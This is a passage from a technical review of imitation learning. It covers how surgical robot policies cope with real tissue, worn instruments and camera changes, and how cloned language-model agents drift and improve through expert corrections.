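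On average, the estimated position was wrong by 6.3 mm for the needle driver and 9.5 mm for the scissors, which is large compared with a tube a few millimetres wide. The labels can still be useful because the policy trains on movements, not positions, so constant errors cancel, though errors that vary from frame to frame do not. For example, if the program places the scissors at depths of 60, 58 and 56 mm when the true values are 51, 49 and 47 mm, it still gets both 2 mm movements right.

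The phantom demonstrations also keep the policy anchored to accurate labels. Each training step uses equal numbers of examples from the two sources and minimizes

L = L_phantom + 0.5 L_video

so the less reliable labels count half as much. This may explain why the method tolerates errors that would ruin a policy with no better source. Yee and colleagues, whose only demonstrations came from sensors clamped to hand-held instruments, compared versions of their data with and without a correction for sensor delays. Without it, the depth error rose from 1.4 to 2.7 mm, and the share of simulated runs in which the policy lifted the appendix fell from 81% to 19%.

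To find out why the videos helped, Chen and colleagues ran control experiments on a second task, picking up a suture needle. They trained the same three policies in four ways and tested them on the familiar suture pad, on pig liver and gallbladder, and on chicken breast with fake blood. The last of these resembled neither the phantom demonstrations nor the videos. The numbers of successes in 60 attempts, adding the three policies together, were:

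| Training data | Suture pad | Pig tissue | Chicken with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 phantom demonstrations | 48 | 11 | 6 |
| 1,000 phantom demonstrations | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 500 phantom, 500 video with all motions set to zero | 43 | 11 | 9 |
| 500 phantom, 500 video with estimated motions | 44 | 25 | 12 |

Doubling the phantom data did not improve performance on tissue. Successes on the two tissue backgrounds fell from 17 to 10 out of 120, a drop that may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra demonstrations specialized the policies further to the phantom. They had already varied the lighting and the positions of the pad, needle and instrument, but every recording showed the same kind of artificial surface. If a policy locates the needle by its contrast with silicone, training on another 500 silicone recordings will only reinforce that strategy.

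The control with motions set to zero was meant to separate the benefit of seeing real tissue from that of the estimated motions. It raised success on the two tissue backgrounds by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 16.7 points with estimated motions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the motion labels provide useful information beyond visual variety.

That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Setting every motion to zero withholds information and also trains the policy to stay still whenever it sees real tissue. A fairer control would use the videos to train only the image-processing part of the network. Chen and colleagues also ran these controls only on the needle task, so the results don't directly explain the larger improvement in gallbladder cutting.

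In another experiment, the policies received the needle's position and direction, estimated from the first image. This raised average success by 8 percentage points on the suture pad, 11 on pig tissue and 13 on chicken. Finding the needle was evidently part of the difficulty, as with the colored dots in SutureBot. The policies with video training still did better on tissue than those without it. GR00T-H with video training and needle position did best, succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts on pig tissue and 9 of 20 on chicken.

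### The same task against a different background

Policies can fail even when the target looks the same as it did in training. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how a robot could catch the loose thread after each stitch and hold it out of the surgeon's way, a task normally done by human assistants. One operator recorded 160 demonstrations with an inexpensive robot arm on a silicone skin pad, which was always surrounded by a blue surgical drape. For the test, Wang and colleagues removed the drape, which exposed the table, instruments and other clutter.

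They compared ACT and a diffusion policy, both trained from scratch, with π0 and SmolVLA, a much smaller vision-language-action model. Each policy made 20 attempts to grasp the thread in each setting:

| Policy | Successes with drape | Successes without drape | Most common failure without drape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10 | 2 | Wrong depth (14) |
| Diffusion | 13 | 2 | No coherent attempt (18) |
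| SmolVLA | 13 | 8 | Wrong depth (11) |
| π0 | 15 | 10 | Wrong depth (8) |

The thread, the pad and the required movement had not changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that ACT had been using the background to judge distance, an accidental cue that causes no errors as long as every recording contains it. The diffusion policy failed differently. In 18 of 20 attempts, it either never moved towards the thread, drifted elsewhere or repeated the same motion without getting closer.

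A human supervisor would probably catch the diffusion policy's failure more easily, because the arm visibly wanders off. An arm that reaches smoothly for the thread and stops a centimetre short looks normal until the last moment. In tissue, a smooth movement that goes a centimetre too far could do much more harm than an aimless one in open space.

Performance fell less for the two vision-language-action models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their pretrained image and language networks. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, in which π0 was the weakest policy on real tissue. The difference may be because Wang and colleagues froze π0's pretrained network and trained only the part that produces actions, while Chen and colleagues retrained the whole model. In the rabbit-surgery simulations, policies became less safe as training altered more of the pretrained image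 network, which fits this explanation. But the two studies also used different robots, cameras and tasks, and neither compared the two ways of training π0.

Nelson and colleagues ran a similar test of GR00T-H, using a wound and lighting absent from the suturing demonstrations. GR00T-H averaged 54% success, compared with 30% and 5% for the other policies they tested. They report the number of trials inconsistently, so the precision of these figures is unclear. A new wound shape slightly changes where the needle has to enter and leave, but the procedure stays the same.

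### A surgeon who points at the target

In Dresden, policies lost much less performance when they moved from a phantom to real tissue. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to assist with bowel surgery. The surgeon points at a section of bowel with an instrument, and the robot grasps the bowel there. It waits until the surgeon grasps the other end, then pulls the bowel straight and keeps it under tension.

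Mazza and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations in a model of the human abdomen. They divided the task into five stages and gave ACT a separate output network for each one. A classifier estimates the probability of each stage from the images, and the policy's action is the average of the five outputs weighted by those probabilities. Two medical students and a surgical resident judged the final image of each run without knowing which policy had produced it.

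In conditions like those in the recordings, the modified ACT succeeded in 17 of 20 runs and ordinary ACT in 10. The researchers then tested each policy five times under each of four new conditions: a section of bowel the surgeon had never pointed at in the recordings, very dim light, artificial fat covering part of the view, and a slightly different camera angle. The modified ACT succeeded in 13 of these 20 runs and ordinary ACT in 6 (p = 0.056).

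Both policies lost four successes out of 20 after the changes, so the modified policy kept the same seven-run lead. Mazza and colleagues describe this as superior robustness, but the results show only that the modified policy was better at the task in general, not that the changes affected it less. They published only the totals, with five runs for each change, so readers can't tell whether dim light was harder than a new section of bowel.

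Ordinary ACT reached the bowel in 16 runs and grasped it in 13 in each set of conditions. Most of its additional failures under the changed conditions came during the pull. Mazza and colleagues observed that its grasps were often too shallow and let the tissue slip, so counting only successful grasps would have missed the effect of the changed conditions.

They next replaced the artificial bowel with pig bowel and ran the modified policy without further training. It succeeded in 12 of 15 runs, or 80% (95% interval 52% to 96%). In two of the three failures, the robot grasped two loops of bowel at once but still completed the pull.

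This is very different from the 12% success rate that Chen and colleagues found when policies moved from a gallbladder phantom to normal tissue. For the Dresden robot, only the bowel changed. The robot's target is also large and soft, so a grasp that lands a few millimetres away may still work. Most importantly, the surgeon's instrument marks the target, which removes much of the need to interpret the anatomy. Saliency maps, which estimate which parts of an image most affect a network's output, suggest that the policy relied on the surgeon's pointing, since the most influential region moved to where the surgeon pointed.

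A human partner can also make up for errors in the robot's movements. After the controlled tests, Wang and colleagues had π0 assist a surgeon who was sewing a phantom wound. The robot handled the thread correctly for 23 of 25 stitches, compared with 15 of 20 attempts in the stricter test. The surgeon sometimes moved the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as people do for a human assistant. Results like these are stronger evidence for robots as assistants than for robots that operate alone.

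### Misjudged depth

Misjudging depth was a common failure in several of these trials, even though the robots, tasks and policies differed. It accounted for most failures in suture following with the drape in place. Wang and colleagues found that more demonstrations did not eliminate it, and policies trained on all 160 recordings still misjudged depth in 20% to 35% of attempts. When the researchers removed the side camera, the rate rose to between 40% and 65%. The images lacked depth information that more demonstrations could not supply, so the policies needed a better view.

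SRT-H and the SurgVIL policies used cameras mounted on the instruments, which help them judge depth. But Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* that instruments with these cameras attached do not fit through the ports used in keyhole surgery. A policy that works on an open laboratory bench may therefore lose one of its best sources of depth information inside a patient.

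Sheng and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct depth from the endoscope's two images, using 30,000 artificial image pairs with known depth and real surgical images whose depth another network had estimated. They then trained a policy to act on the network's internal representation. They report strong "spatial generalization", but for picking up a peg, both test areas lie within areas covered by the training demonstrations, one by about 120 recordings and the other by about 60. Success there shows that the policy can handle new positions among familiar ones, which is easier than handling a new area or a new anatomy.

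### Living tissue

An *ex vivo* organ does not bleed or move with the animal's breathing, so it lacks much of what makes surgery difficult. When Hansen and colleagues recorded training data for SRT-H, a third robot arm held the organ nearly vertical, a rack supported it from below, and the endoscope stayed still. The gallbladder would therefore have appeared in roughly the same position each time.

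Dead tissue also hides the consequences of mistakes. A clip that closes an artery only partly looks much like one that closes it fully, because no blood escapes from either. A trial on dead tissue can show whether the robot clipped and cut in the right places, but not whether a living patient would have bled or leaked bile afterwards.

Few imitation-learned policies have operated on live animals. The Johns Hopkins robot that operated on a live pig in 2022 did not test imitation learning, because it relied on specially marked tissue and a fixed plan, according to The Robot Report. Mazza and colleagues tried their bowel policy in live pigs and show two successful runs, but they give no success rate to compare with the 80% achieved on pig bowel outside the body. They report that the policy sometimes failed to grasp the bowel, evidently in part because it lacked depth information.

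The rabbit trial by Yee and colleagues provides the clearest count, with three successes in four animals. The 95% interval for the true success rate is wide, from 19% to 99%. The policy had trained on 849 demonstrations from four other live rabbits. Because the surgeon chose each stage, the trial measured how well the policy carried out the stages, not whether it could manage the whole operation.

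The electrosurgery instrument, which cuts tissue with an electric current, had additional safeguards outside the policy. It switched on only if the policy's signal passed a threshold twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator's safety switch allowed it. Three operations succeeded with these safeguards and a surgeon in charge of the sequence, so they do not show what the policy would do without those protections.

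The surgeon rehearsed the cut several times on each demonstration animal with the current off, then divided the appendix once, much as Hansen and colleagues had done with scissors on pig gallbladders. The 849 demonstrations therefore contain at most four examples of the current cutting tissue.

Yee and colleagues also recorded 533 demonstrations on dead rabbits. They used them to choose the policy's design but trained the final version from scratch on live animals. They write that pretraining on the dead tissue "did not change a single in-vivo decision". The final test used only four animals, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

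The four test rabbits differed from the four that supplied the recordings, as individual animals do, but the trial did not deliberately include abnormal anatomy. To test an imitation-learned policy on unusual anatomy in live animals, researchers would need to scan and select the animals beforehand.

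## Worn instruments, replaced cameras and other hardware changes

Even on ordinary anatomy, a policy can fail because the robot has changed since the demonstrations were recorded. It may choose the right movement and still put the instrument in the wrong place. Such changes are routine in hospitals. When Paradis, Hwang and colleagues studied the problem in *Intermittent Visual Servoing* (2020), hospitals could use each da Vinci instrument for only ten operations, and the heat and pressure of sterilization wore it further between patients.

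### Why the same command moves two robots differently

The da Vinci's motors move its instruments by pulling cables. The encoders that measure movement sit beside the motors, far from the joints, so the robot has to calculate each joint's angle from how far a motor has turned. *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit* (Cui, Cartucho and colleagues, 2022) describes how this calculation goes wrong on the dVRK, which laboratories build from retired hospital robots.

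Cables stretch under load and rub against their pulleys, so a motor can turn slightly before the joint follows. This contributes to hysteresis, where the joint's position depends on both the motor's current position and the direction the joint last moved. Wear adds slack. The instrument's shaft also has some play inside the tube that guides it into the body, and it bends when it pushes against something. The encoders don't measure either effect. The potentiometers, a second set of sensors, drift over time and need recalibration.

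Published estimates of the resulting error vary widely. Cui and colleagues cite differences of up to 1.02 mm between the reported and true position of the tip, while Paradis and colleagues cite errors of up to 6 mm. The largest figure, 5 cm, covers the whole arm, including the set-up joints, which staff move by hand before an operation and whose only position sensors are potentiometers. Surgical tasks often require the tip to be within 2 mm of its target, according to *Automating Surgical Peg Transfer* (2020).

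Surgeons correct for these errors by eye, moving their hands a little further if the tip stops short. Engineers can calibrate an automated system by measuring the tip's true position at many points and fitting a correction. *Fast and Reliable Autonomous Surgical Debridement with Cable-Driven Robots* (2017) reports errors within 1 mm after calibration. But cable tension differs slightly between instruments, and a fixed correction becomes outdated as the cables wear. The problem persists in current robots, according to *MACAW* (2026).

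### Commanding a position or a movement

The effect of a constant error depends on whether the policy outputs absolute or relative commands. An absolute command gives the position the tip should reach, while a relative command gives the distance it should move from its current position.

Suppose the robot's reading along one axis is r = x + b, where x is the tip's true position and b is a constant offset. During the recordings, b was +3 mm. Someone then repositioned the arm before the policy was used, and b became −1 mm. In both cases the tip starts at a true position of 40 mm and the tissue is at 50 mm.

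| | During recording (b = +3 mm) | In use (b = −1 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading at the start | 43 mm | 39 mm |
| True position after "go to 53 mm" | 50 mm | 54 mm |
| True position after "move 10 mm" | 50 mm | 50 mm |

The absolute command misses by the difference between the two offsets, 3 − (−1) = 4 mm. The relative command is the difference between two readings with the same offset, so the offset cancels.

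Relative commands do not cancel scaling or angular errors. If stretched cables deliver 95% of each movement, a 10 mm command moves the tip 9.5 mm. The policy can reduce the remaining gap to 0.025 mm with a second short movement if a new camera image shows the gap. If the assumed angle between the robot's camera and its arm is off by 10°, a 10 mm movement ends about 1.7 mm from its target. Relative commands therefore work best when the policy receives a new image after each short movement.

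### The first Surgical Robot Transformer

Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, tested this idea on the dVRK. SRT was the predecessor of the gallbladder policy SRT-H. Its input was images from the endoscope and two instrument cameras, without any readings from the arms. The researchers compared three ways of expressing its actions:

- **Absolute:** the position and orientation of each instrument tip as measured from the endoscope.
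- **Tool-centric:** the change in position and orientation, measured along the instrument's own axes.
- **Hybrid:** the change in position along the endoscope's axes, and the change in orientation relative to the instrument.

The researchers first recorded a figure-eight movement and replayed it in each form. With the arms positioned as they were during recording, all three versions stayed within 1 mm of the original on average. After they moved the set-up joints, the average error of the absolute version rose from 0.6 mm to 1.9 mm in one arrangement and 2.8 mm in another. The two relative versions stayed at 0.9 mm or less.

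They then trained policies on demonstrations from a single operator: 224 of lifting the corner of a rubber pad, 250 of picking up a needle and passing it to the other instrument, and 500 of tying a knot. The successes were:

| Policy | Actions | Lift pad | Pick up and pass needle | Tie knot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Absolute | 0 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 20 |
| ACT | Tool-centric | 10 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 18 of 20 |
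| ACT | Hybrid | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 18 of 20 |
| ACT, no instrument cameras | Hybrid | Not tested | 6 of 9 | 4 of 20 |
| Diffusion | Hybrid | 10 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 20 |

The absolute policy almost never reached its target and often hit the pad underneath. A replay error of 2 or 3 mm seems too small to explain failure in all 39 runs, so the training data may have been part of the problem. The operator recorded over several days and staff positioned the arms by hand, which may have changed the offset between sessions. The same image would then have been paired with different absolute positions, much as happens when surgeons with conflicting habits supply the recordings.

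The tool-centric policy's failures happened while it was passing the needle, after one gripper had turned about 90°. Kim and colleagues suggest that the policy had trouble judging the gripper's new orientation, which it needed in order to move in the right direction. The hybrid version avoids this problem by measuring movement along the endoscope's fixed axes.

Kim and colleagues also write that removing and reinstalling the instruments has little effect on the policy. Their success counts don't separate runs before and after reinstallation, so the replay test, which concerns the set-up joints, is better evidence.

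Relative actions have since become standard in surgical imitation learning. Sheng and colleagues say that learning from absolute positions is infeasible on such robots, although they keep an absolute angle for the jaws, which doesn't depend on the arm's position. Mazza and colleagues use relative movements in their bowel policy and, like SRT, leave the arm's readings out of the input. Nelson and colleagues converted all of GR00T-H's training data to relative tip movements so the model didn't have to learn the geometry of every robot.

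### Tests that change the instrument or the camera

The most direct test of instrument changes is from 2020. Paradis and colleagues automated a training exercise in which the robot moves small blocks between pegs. A conventional program brought the instrument close to each block or peg, then an imitation-learned policy made small corrections from camera images, ten times a second. They trained it on 180 demonstrations of about two seconds each, all with instrument A, and tested it on A and on two other needle drivers, B and C. For comparison, they also ran the robot without any correction and with calibrations fitted to each instrument. The success rates over roughly 120 block transfers per test were:

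| Instrument in use | No correction | Calibrated for A | Calibrated for B | Calibrated for C | Learned policy, trained on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 98% | 48% | 55% | 99% |
| B | 31% | 59% | 98% | 67% | 99% |
| C | 47% | 28% | 82% | 97% | 100% |

Calibration worked well only on the instrument it was made for. Calibrating for instrument A gave worse results on instrument C than no correction. The learned policy transferred between instruments because each correction only had to bring the tip closer to the target. In theory, a response that steadies one machine can destabilize another, but these three instruments evidently differed too little for that to happen.

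The task was easy in other respects. The blocks were rigid, a camera looked straight down at them, and the policy corrected the position in only two dimensions. The same approach may work less well in tissue, where an instrument can block the camera's view or do damage before the next correction.

Haworth and colleagues made a larger change in their suturing experiments. The policies had trained with forceps on the left arm and a needle driver on the right, and the researchers switched the two. Out of ten attempts at each task, the policies succeeded this often:

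| Policy | Instruments | Pick up needle | Throw | Pull needle through | Tie knot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | As in training | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| ACT | Switched | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| π0 | As in training | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| π0 | Switched | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

ACT could still drive the needle through the wound, with an average entry-point error of 1.1 mm compared with 1.5 mm before, so aiming was evidently not the main problem. The failures were mostly in tasks that involve grasping the needle or thread, which suggests that the shape or appearance of the jaws mattered more than cable errors. But the test changed all of these at once, so it can't show which was responsible.

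Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*, trained ACT on 80 demonstrations of placing a peg on a stick, then shifted or turned the camera. ACT succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the camera in its original position, 15 after a 1 cm shift and 7 after a 3 cm shift. Turning the camera by 5° reduced the count to 10, and by 10° to 3. Performance declined even though the demonstrations included some variation in camera position.

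Yan and colleagues' own policy, trained in simulation with random camera positions and joint errors, did better, succeeding 13 times after the 3 cm shift and 8 times after the 10° turn. Its training combined reinforcement learning with DAgger, and it receives a path to follow, so it is not directly comparable to a policy that learns the whole task from human recordings. Mazza and colleagues took a simpler approach and recorded 50 demonstrations with the endoscope at random angles. They report that a policy trained on these also worked from angles missing from the recordings.

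Another experiment by Yan and colleagues shows that the robot's error varies across its workspace. They replayed a recorded movement after shifting the whole task sideways. The replay succeeded in all 20 attempts at shifts of up to 2 cm, but never at 4 cm or more. The original path had worked because the operator had unknowingly compensated for the robot's errors at that location. Their learned policy, which tracked the instrument in the camera image, still succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts at 4 cm.

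### Wear during the suturing trials

The hardware changed unintentionally while Nelson and colleagues were testing GR00T-H. The instruments wore enough to change how their cables moved, and the researchers had to replace instrument cameras with units that had slightly different optics. ACT had originally completed 3 of 10 sutures, but on the changed hardware it completed none of 20, while GR00T-H completed 5 of 20. Nelson and colleagues suggest that training on varied surgical data made GR00T-H more resilient to gradual hardware changes.

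This is plausible, but the trials were not designed to test it. GR00T-H has no score from before the changes, so its decline is unknown. It might have completed half the sutures with new instruments and then lost more successes than ACT did.

The test itself may also have contributed to ACT's decline. Haworth and colleagues varied only the needle's position between trials, while Nelson and colleagues also varied the robot's configuration and the suture pad's position, which makes the test harder even with new instruments. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p ≈ 0.03), but it could reflect the harder test, the worn instruments, the new cameras or some combination.

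A controlled experiment would run both policies with new and worn instruments while keeping the cameras and task positions the same, then repeat the comparison with the old and new cameras. No published study seems to have done this, or to have tracked a learned surgical policy's performance as a single instrument wore out. Paradis and colleagues compared instruments with different amounts of wear, but this doesn't show how performance changes over one instrument's life. Since instruments have a limited number of uses, a laboratory could repeat the same test after an instrument's first, fifth and tenth uses.

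### A separate output layer for each robot

GR00T-H shares most of its network across robots, but each robot configuration has its own last layer, which turns the network's internal result into a movement. Even two robots of the same model can have different last layers. Nelson and colleagues explain that cable stretch, hysteresis and wear vary between machines, and that a shared layer would mix these differences together and make the predicted actions less accurate.

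Suppose robot A has slack cables and moves its tip 9 mm for every 10 mm commanded, while robot B moves exactly as far as commanded. To move the tip 9 mm, an operator commands 10 mm on A and 9 mm on B. If the images look alike, a shared output layer has to output something between the two commands. Separate layers can learn the right command for each robot, but those commands stay right only while the robots behave as they did during the recordings. If a technician later tightens A's cables to remove the slack, A's layer will still command 10 mm and the tip will move 1 mm too far.

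GR00T-H has no output layer for a robot outside its training data, so the model would need fine-tuning on demonstrations from that robot before a hospital could use the two together. The MIRA test suggests that this may not take much data, but nobody has established whether the model would need more fine-tuning after each major repair.

### What people still handle

In the SRT-H trial, people loaded the clips and changed the instruments. The robot had to clip and then cut each of two tubes, which implies at least three instrument changes per gallbladder. SRT-H's eight successes therefore suggest that the policy can still work after staff refit the instruments it trained with. They don't show that it could load a clip itself, notice a badly loaded one or use an unfamiliar clip applier.

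Paradis and colleagues cite estimates that instrument changes take up 10% to 30% of operating time in ordinary surgery, and that surgeons may use up to four instruments in quick succession on a single arm. An operation that needs more kinds of instrument than the gallbladder trial would expose the policy to more combinations of cable tension and jaw shape.

None of these trials deliberately included a broken instrument, such as one with a snapped cable or a jaw that no longer closes fully. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that GR00T-H cannot detect or respond to instrument failure. Relative commands don't help here, because a correction works only if the instrument moves in roughly the intended direction.

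Some of these faults are harder to recognize without force measurements. When an instrument pulls on tissue, its shaft can bend without changing the encoder readings. The policy must then estimate the tension from images, in which a weak grip may look much like a firm one until the tissue slips. Nelson and colleagues mention force measurements in only one of Open-H's 119 datasets. It covers ultrasound scanning, which they left out of GR00T-H's training.

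## Experiments with software agents trained by imitation

Software agents have no instruments that wear out, and a computer executes the same typed command in the same way every time. Researchers can also run an agent thousands of times without hurting anyone. This makes it easier to separate the effects of an agent's errors from the effects of a changed environment.

### Behavior cloning with text as the action

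A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, then writes some reasoning and a command, such as a search or a click. A program executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next command. At turn t, the model's input is the whole history

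hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

where each a is something the model wrote and each o is text from the environment, such as a web page or an error message.

In trajectory fine-tuning, an expert first completes many tasks in this loop. The expert is usually a stronger language model, not a person. A weaker model, the student, then trains on the recorded runs, or trajectories, by minimizing

L(θ) = −Σₜ Σⱼ log π_θ(aₜ,ⱼ | hₜ, aₜ,₁, …, aₜ,ⱼ₋₁)

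where aₜ,ⱼ is token j of the expert's action at turn t. The loss skips the environment's tokens. For each turn, the inner sum is the log-probability of the complete action, so this is behavior cloning with a piece of text in place of a movement. AI researchers usually call it supervised fine-tuning.

Unlike a small surgical policy trained from scratch, the student has already learned from a large amount of text, so it can often do part of the task before it trains on any demonstrations. Fine-tuning can add to that ability or damage it. The student's own words also become part of its later input, so its reasoning alone can move it away from the situations in the expert's demonstrations, even if it has changed nothing in the files or on the website.

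### Drift in coding agents

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift in agents that repair software. It scored the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. For each report, the agent must find the fault, edit the code and submit a fix that passes the project's tests, which can take up to 80 turns.

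For the drift measurement, they took two students that had cloned Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran students and expert repeatedly on ten practice problems. Another network converted the history at each turn into 4,096 numbers that represent its content. The researchers then fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the student's histories and another to the expert's, and calculated the Fréchet distance d between them:

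d² = ‖μ_S − μ_E‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_E − 2(Σ_S Σ_E)^½)

μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each curve. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed very low.

Policy-induced shift predicts this pattern, but the distance doesn't measure how much harm the drift does, since a student that fixes the right bug by a different route also moves away from the expert. Each curve was fitted to only ten runs, which is very few for 4,096 dimensions.

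To counter the drift, Lauffer and colleagues adapted DAgger, the method that collects expert labels in states the learner reaches. Their version, called on-policy expert corrections, works as follows:

1. The student starts a task and works until a randomly chosen turn between 0 and 30.
2. The expert takes over with the student's history. Nobody tells it that another model wrote the first part.
3. The expert finishes the task, and the researchers keep the run only if the fix passes all the tests.
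4. A filter removes runs that contain the same command three times in a row, or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.
5. The student trains on the expert's part of each remaining run.

In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert took over and fixed it. In standard DAgger, the expert supplies only one action for each state, so there is no finished fix to test. Letting the expert finish loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee but makes it possible to discard corrections that didn't work.

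In the larger of two experiments, the student was a model with 32 billion parameters that had already cloned 2,000 of Claude's runs. Lauffer and colleagues then trained it on different combinations of additional data:

| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
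| The same 2,961, without the repetition filter | 36.4% |
| The same 2,961, also copying the student's part | 31.8% |

Replacing about a third of the expert's runs with corrected ones, while keeping the total number of runs almost the same, raised the score from 36% to 40%, or by 20 problems. The gain could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19 if the two scores are treated as independent), but a 7-billion-parameter student model improved by a similar proportion.

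A successful run can contain many useless steps, and the last two rows show that cloning copies them along with the good ones. Every run in the training data ended in a working fix, yet copying the student's part as well removed almost all of the benefit. The repetition filter removed fewer than 4% of the runs, but leaving them in lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points.

The agent still got stuck after training on the corrections. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the failed runs. After training on expert runs alone, 17.6% of failures ended without a submitted fix, and half of those were stuck in a loop. After training on the best mixture of corrected and expert runs, the figures were 18.1% and 54%.

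Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found in *LLM4Cov* that corrections work better when they start from the student's own mistakes. Their agent writes test programs for chip designs, and a simulator measures how much of each design a program exercises. With the same number of simulator runs and amount of training data, a teacher's corrections of the student's drafts produced a better student than the teacher's corrections of its own drafts.

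The 4-billion-parameter student passed 60.2% of tests after training on the teacher's runs and 67.0% after a further stage with corrections of its weakest drafts. A final stage trained it on its own best repairs and raised its pass rate to 69.2%, above the 63.9% of its 30-billion-parameter teacher. This last gain goes beyond imitating the teacher, because the simulator's scores determined which repairs the student copied.

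### Endless searching in an online shop

Training an agent to copy a better one can also be worse than not training it at all. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Corrected Actions* using WebShop, a simulated online store with 1,000 products. The agent receives a request for a product with certain features and a price limit, and can take up to 30 actions to search, open pages, choose options and buy. It succeeds only if the item it buys meets every requirement.

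The expert was Gemma 4 31B, which succeeded in 53.1% of WebShop runs. Zeng and colleagues also tested the agents on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer while following a company's written rules. The expert succeeded in 65.1% of those. The table compares three smaller students before training, after cloning the expert, and after training on critiques of their own mistakes:

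| Benchmark | Student | Untrained | Cloned expert | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 19.1% | 65.3% |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 16.4% | 62.6% |
| WebShop | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 15.0% | 58.9% |
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 50.4% | 46.6% |
| τ²-Bench | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| τ²-Bench | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 53.3% | 60.3% |

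In WebShop, the cloned students often kept searching for new items until they ran out of actions without buying anything. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the students had learned how the expert explores but not when it stops. External shift cannot explain the failure, because the store and the type of request were the same in training and testing.

The training loss may explain this. If an expert run has ten actions, nine are searches and clicks and only one is the purchase, so a student that gives buying slightly too low a probability has only a slightly higher loss. During a run, however, each extra search makes the history longer and less like the expert's recorded runs, which may make the student even less likely to buy. Alternatively, the small students may have been unable to tell whether an item met the request, a judgment the expert may have made without writing down its reasons.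 The published experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

For the critiques, the students first attempted the tasks themselves. The expert reviewed every turn, using information hidden from the students, such as the reference solution. Whenever it found a mistake, it wrote an explanation and a better action. The students trained to produce both with the mistake still in their input.

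Training on the better actions alone raised WebShop success to 54.6% and 59.2% for the Gemma students and 31.6% for Nemotron. Adding the explanations raised it by a further 3 to 27 percentage points. Part of the advantage over cloning comes from the hidden information, since removing it lowered success on τ²-Bench by 7.5 points on average. Still, the students got better at shopping when the expert corrected their attempts, and worse when they copied the same expert's attempts.

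### Wrong choices in the expert's own situations

Drift doesn't account for all the weaknesses of cloned agents. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, greatly improved such agents using only situations from the expert's recordings. In each recorded state s, the student proposes four possible actions. A program discards any that are equivalent to the expert's action a⁺ and selects the remaining one that the student considers most likely, a⁻. Training then minimizes

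L = −log σ(β[log(π_θ(a⁺|s) / π_θ(a⁻|s)) − log(π_ref(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s))])

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, π_ref is a frozen copy of the cloned student, and β controls the strength of the preference and is smaller for longer actions. The loss falls as the student favors the expert's action over its own likely mistake more strongly than the frozen copy does. Chen and Yuille add the ordinary cloning loss so that the student keeps writing valid commands. They also vary tool names and command formats so that the student cannot just learn to favor one format.

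A 9-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 16.5% on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, before training, 21.7% after cloning and 23.8% after cloning with varied names and formats. Agentic-DPO raised it to 41.4%, about the same as reinforcement learning (40.0%), while using roughly an eighth of the resources per training step.

The cloned student evidently had not learned everything it could from the recorded situations. A low success rate by itself is therefore not evidence of distribution shift. Better choices in familiar states may also keep an agent from drifting into unfamiliar ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much drift contributed to the original failures. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method cannot discover states that only the student reaches.

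### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Other experiments change the environment and compare the agent's performance before and after. *KEEPER* (2026) reports results for a cloned agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, in familiar and new rooms. Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Orchestrator*, trained an agent to repair faulty plans and kept four of their eleven planning domains out of its training data. Chen and Yuille changed details such as tool names and command formats in a tool-use test. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Agents trained by plain cloning succeeded this often:

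| Task | Change | Familiar | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | New rooms | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| Tool use | New tool names, formats and similar details | 78.5% | 74.2% |
| Plan repair | New planning domains | Not stated | About 5 to 8 points lower |
| Sokoban | Larger grid | 98% | 64% |
| Sokoban | Second box | 98% | 35% |
| Sokoban | Larger grid and second box | 98% | 19% |
| Sokoban | New names for the four moves | 98% | 0% |

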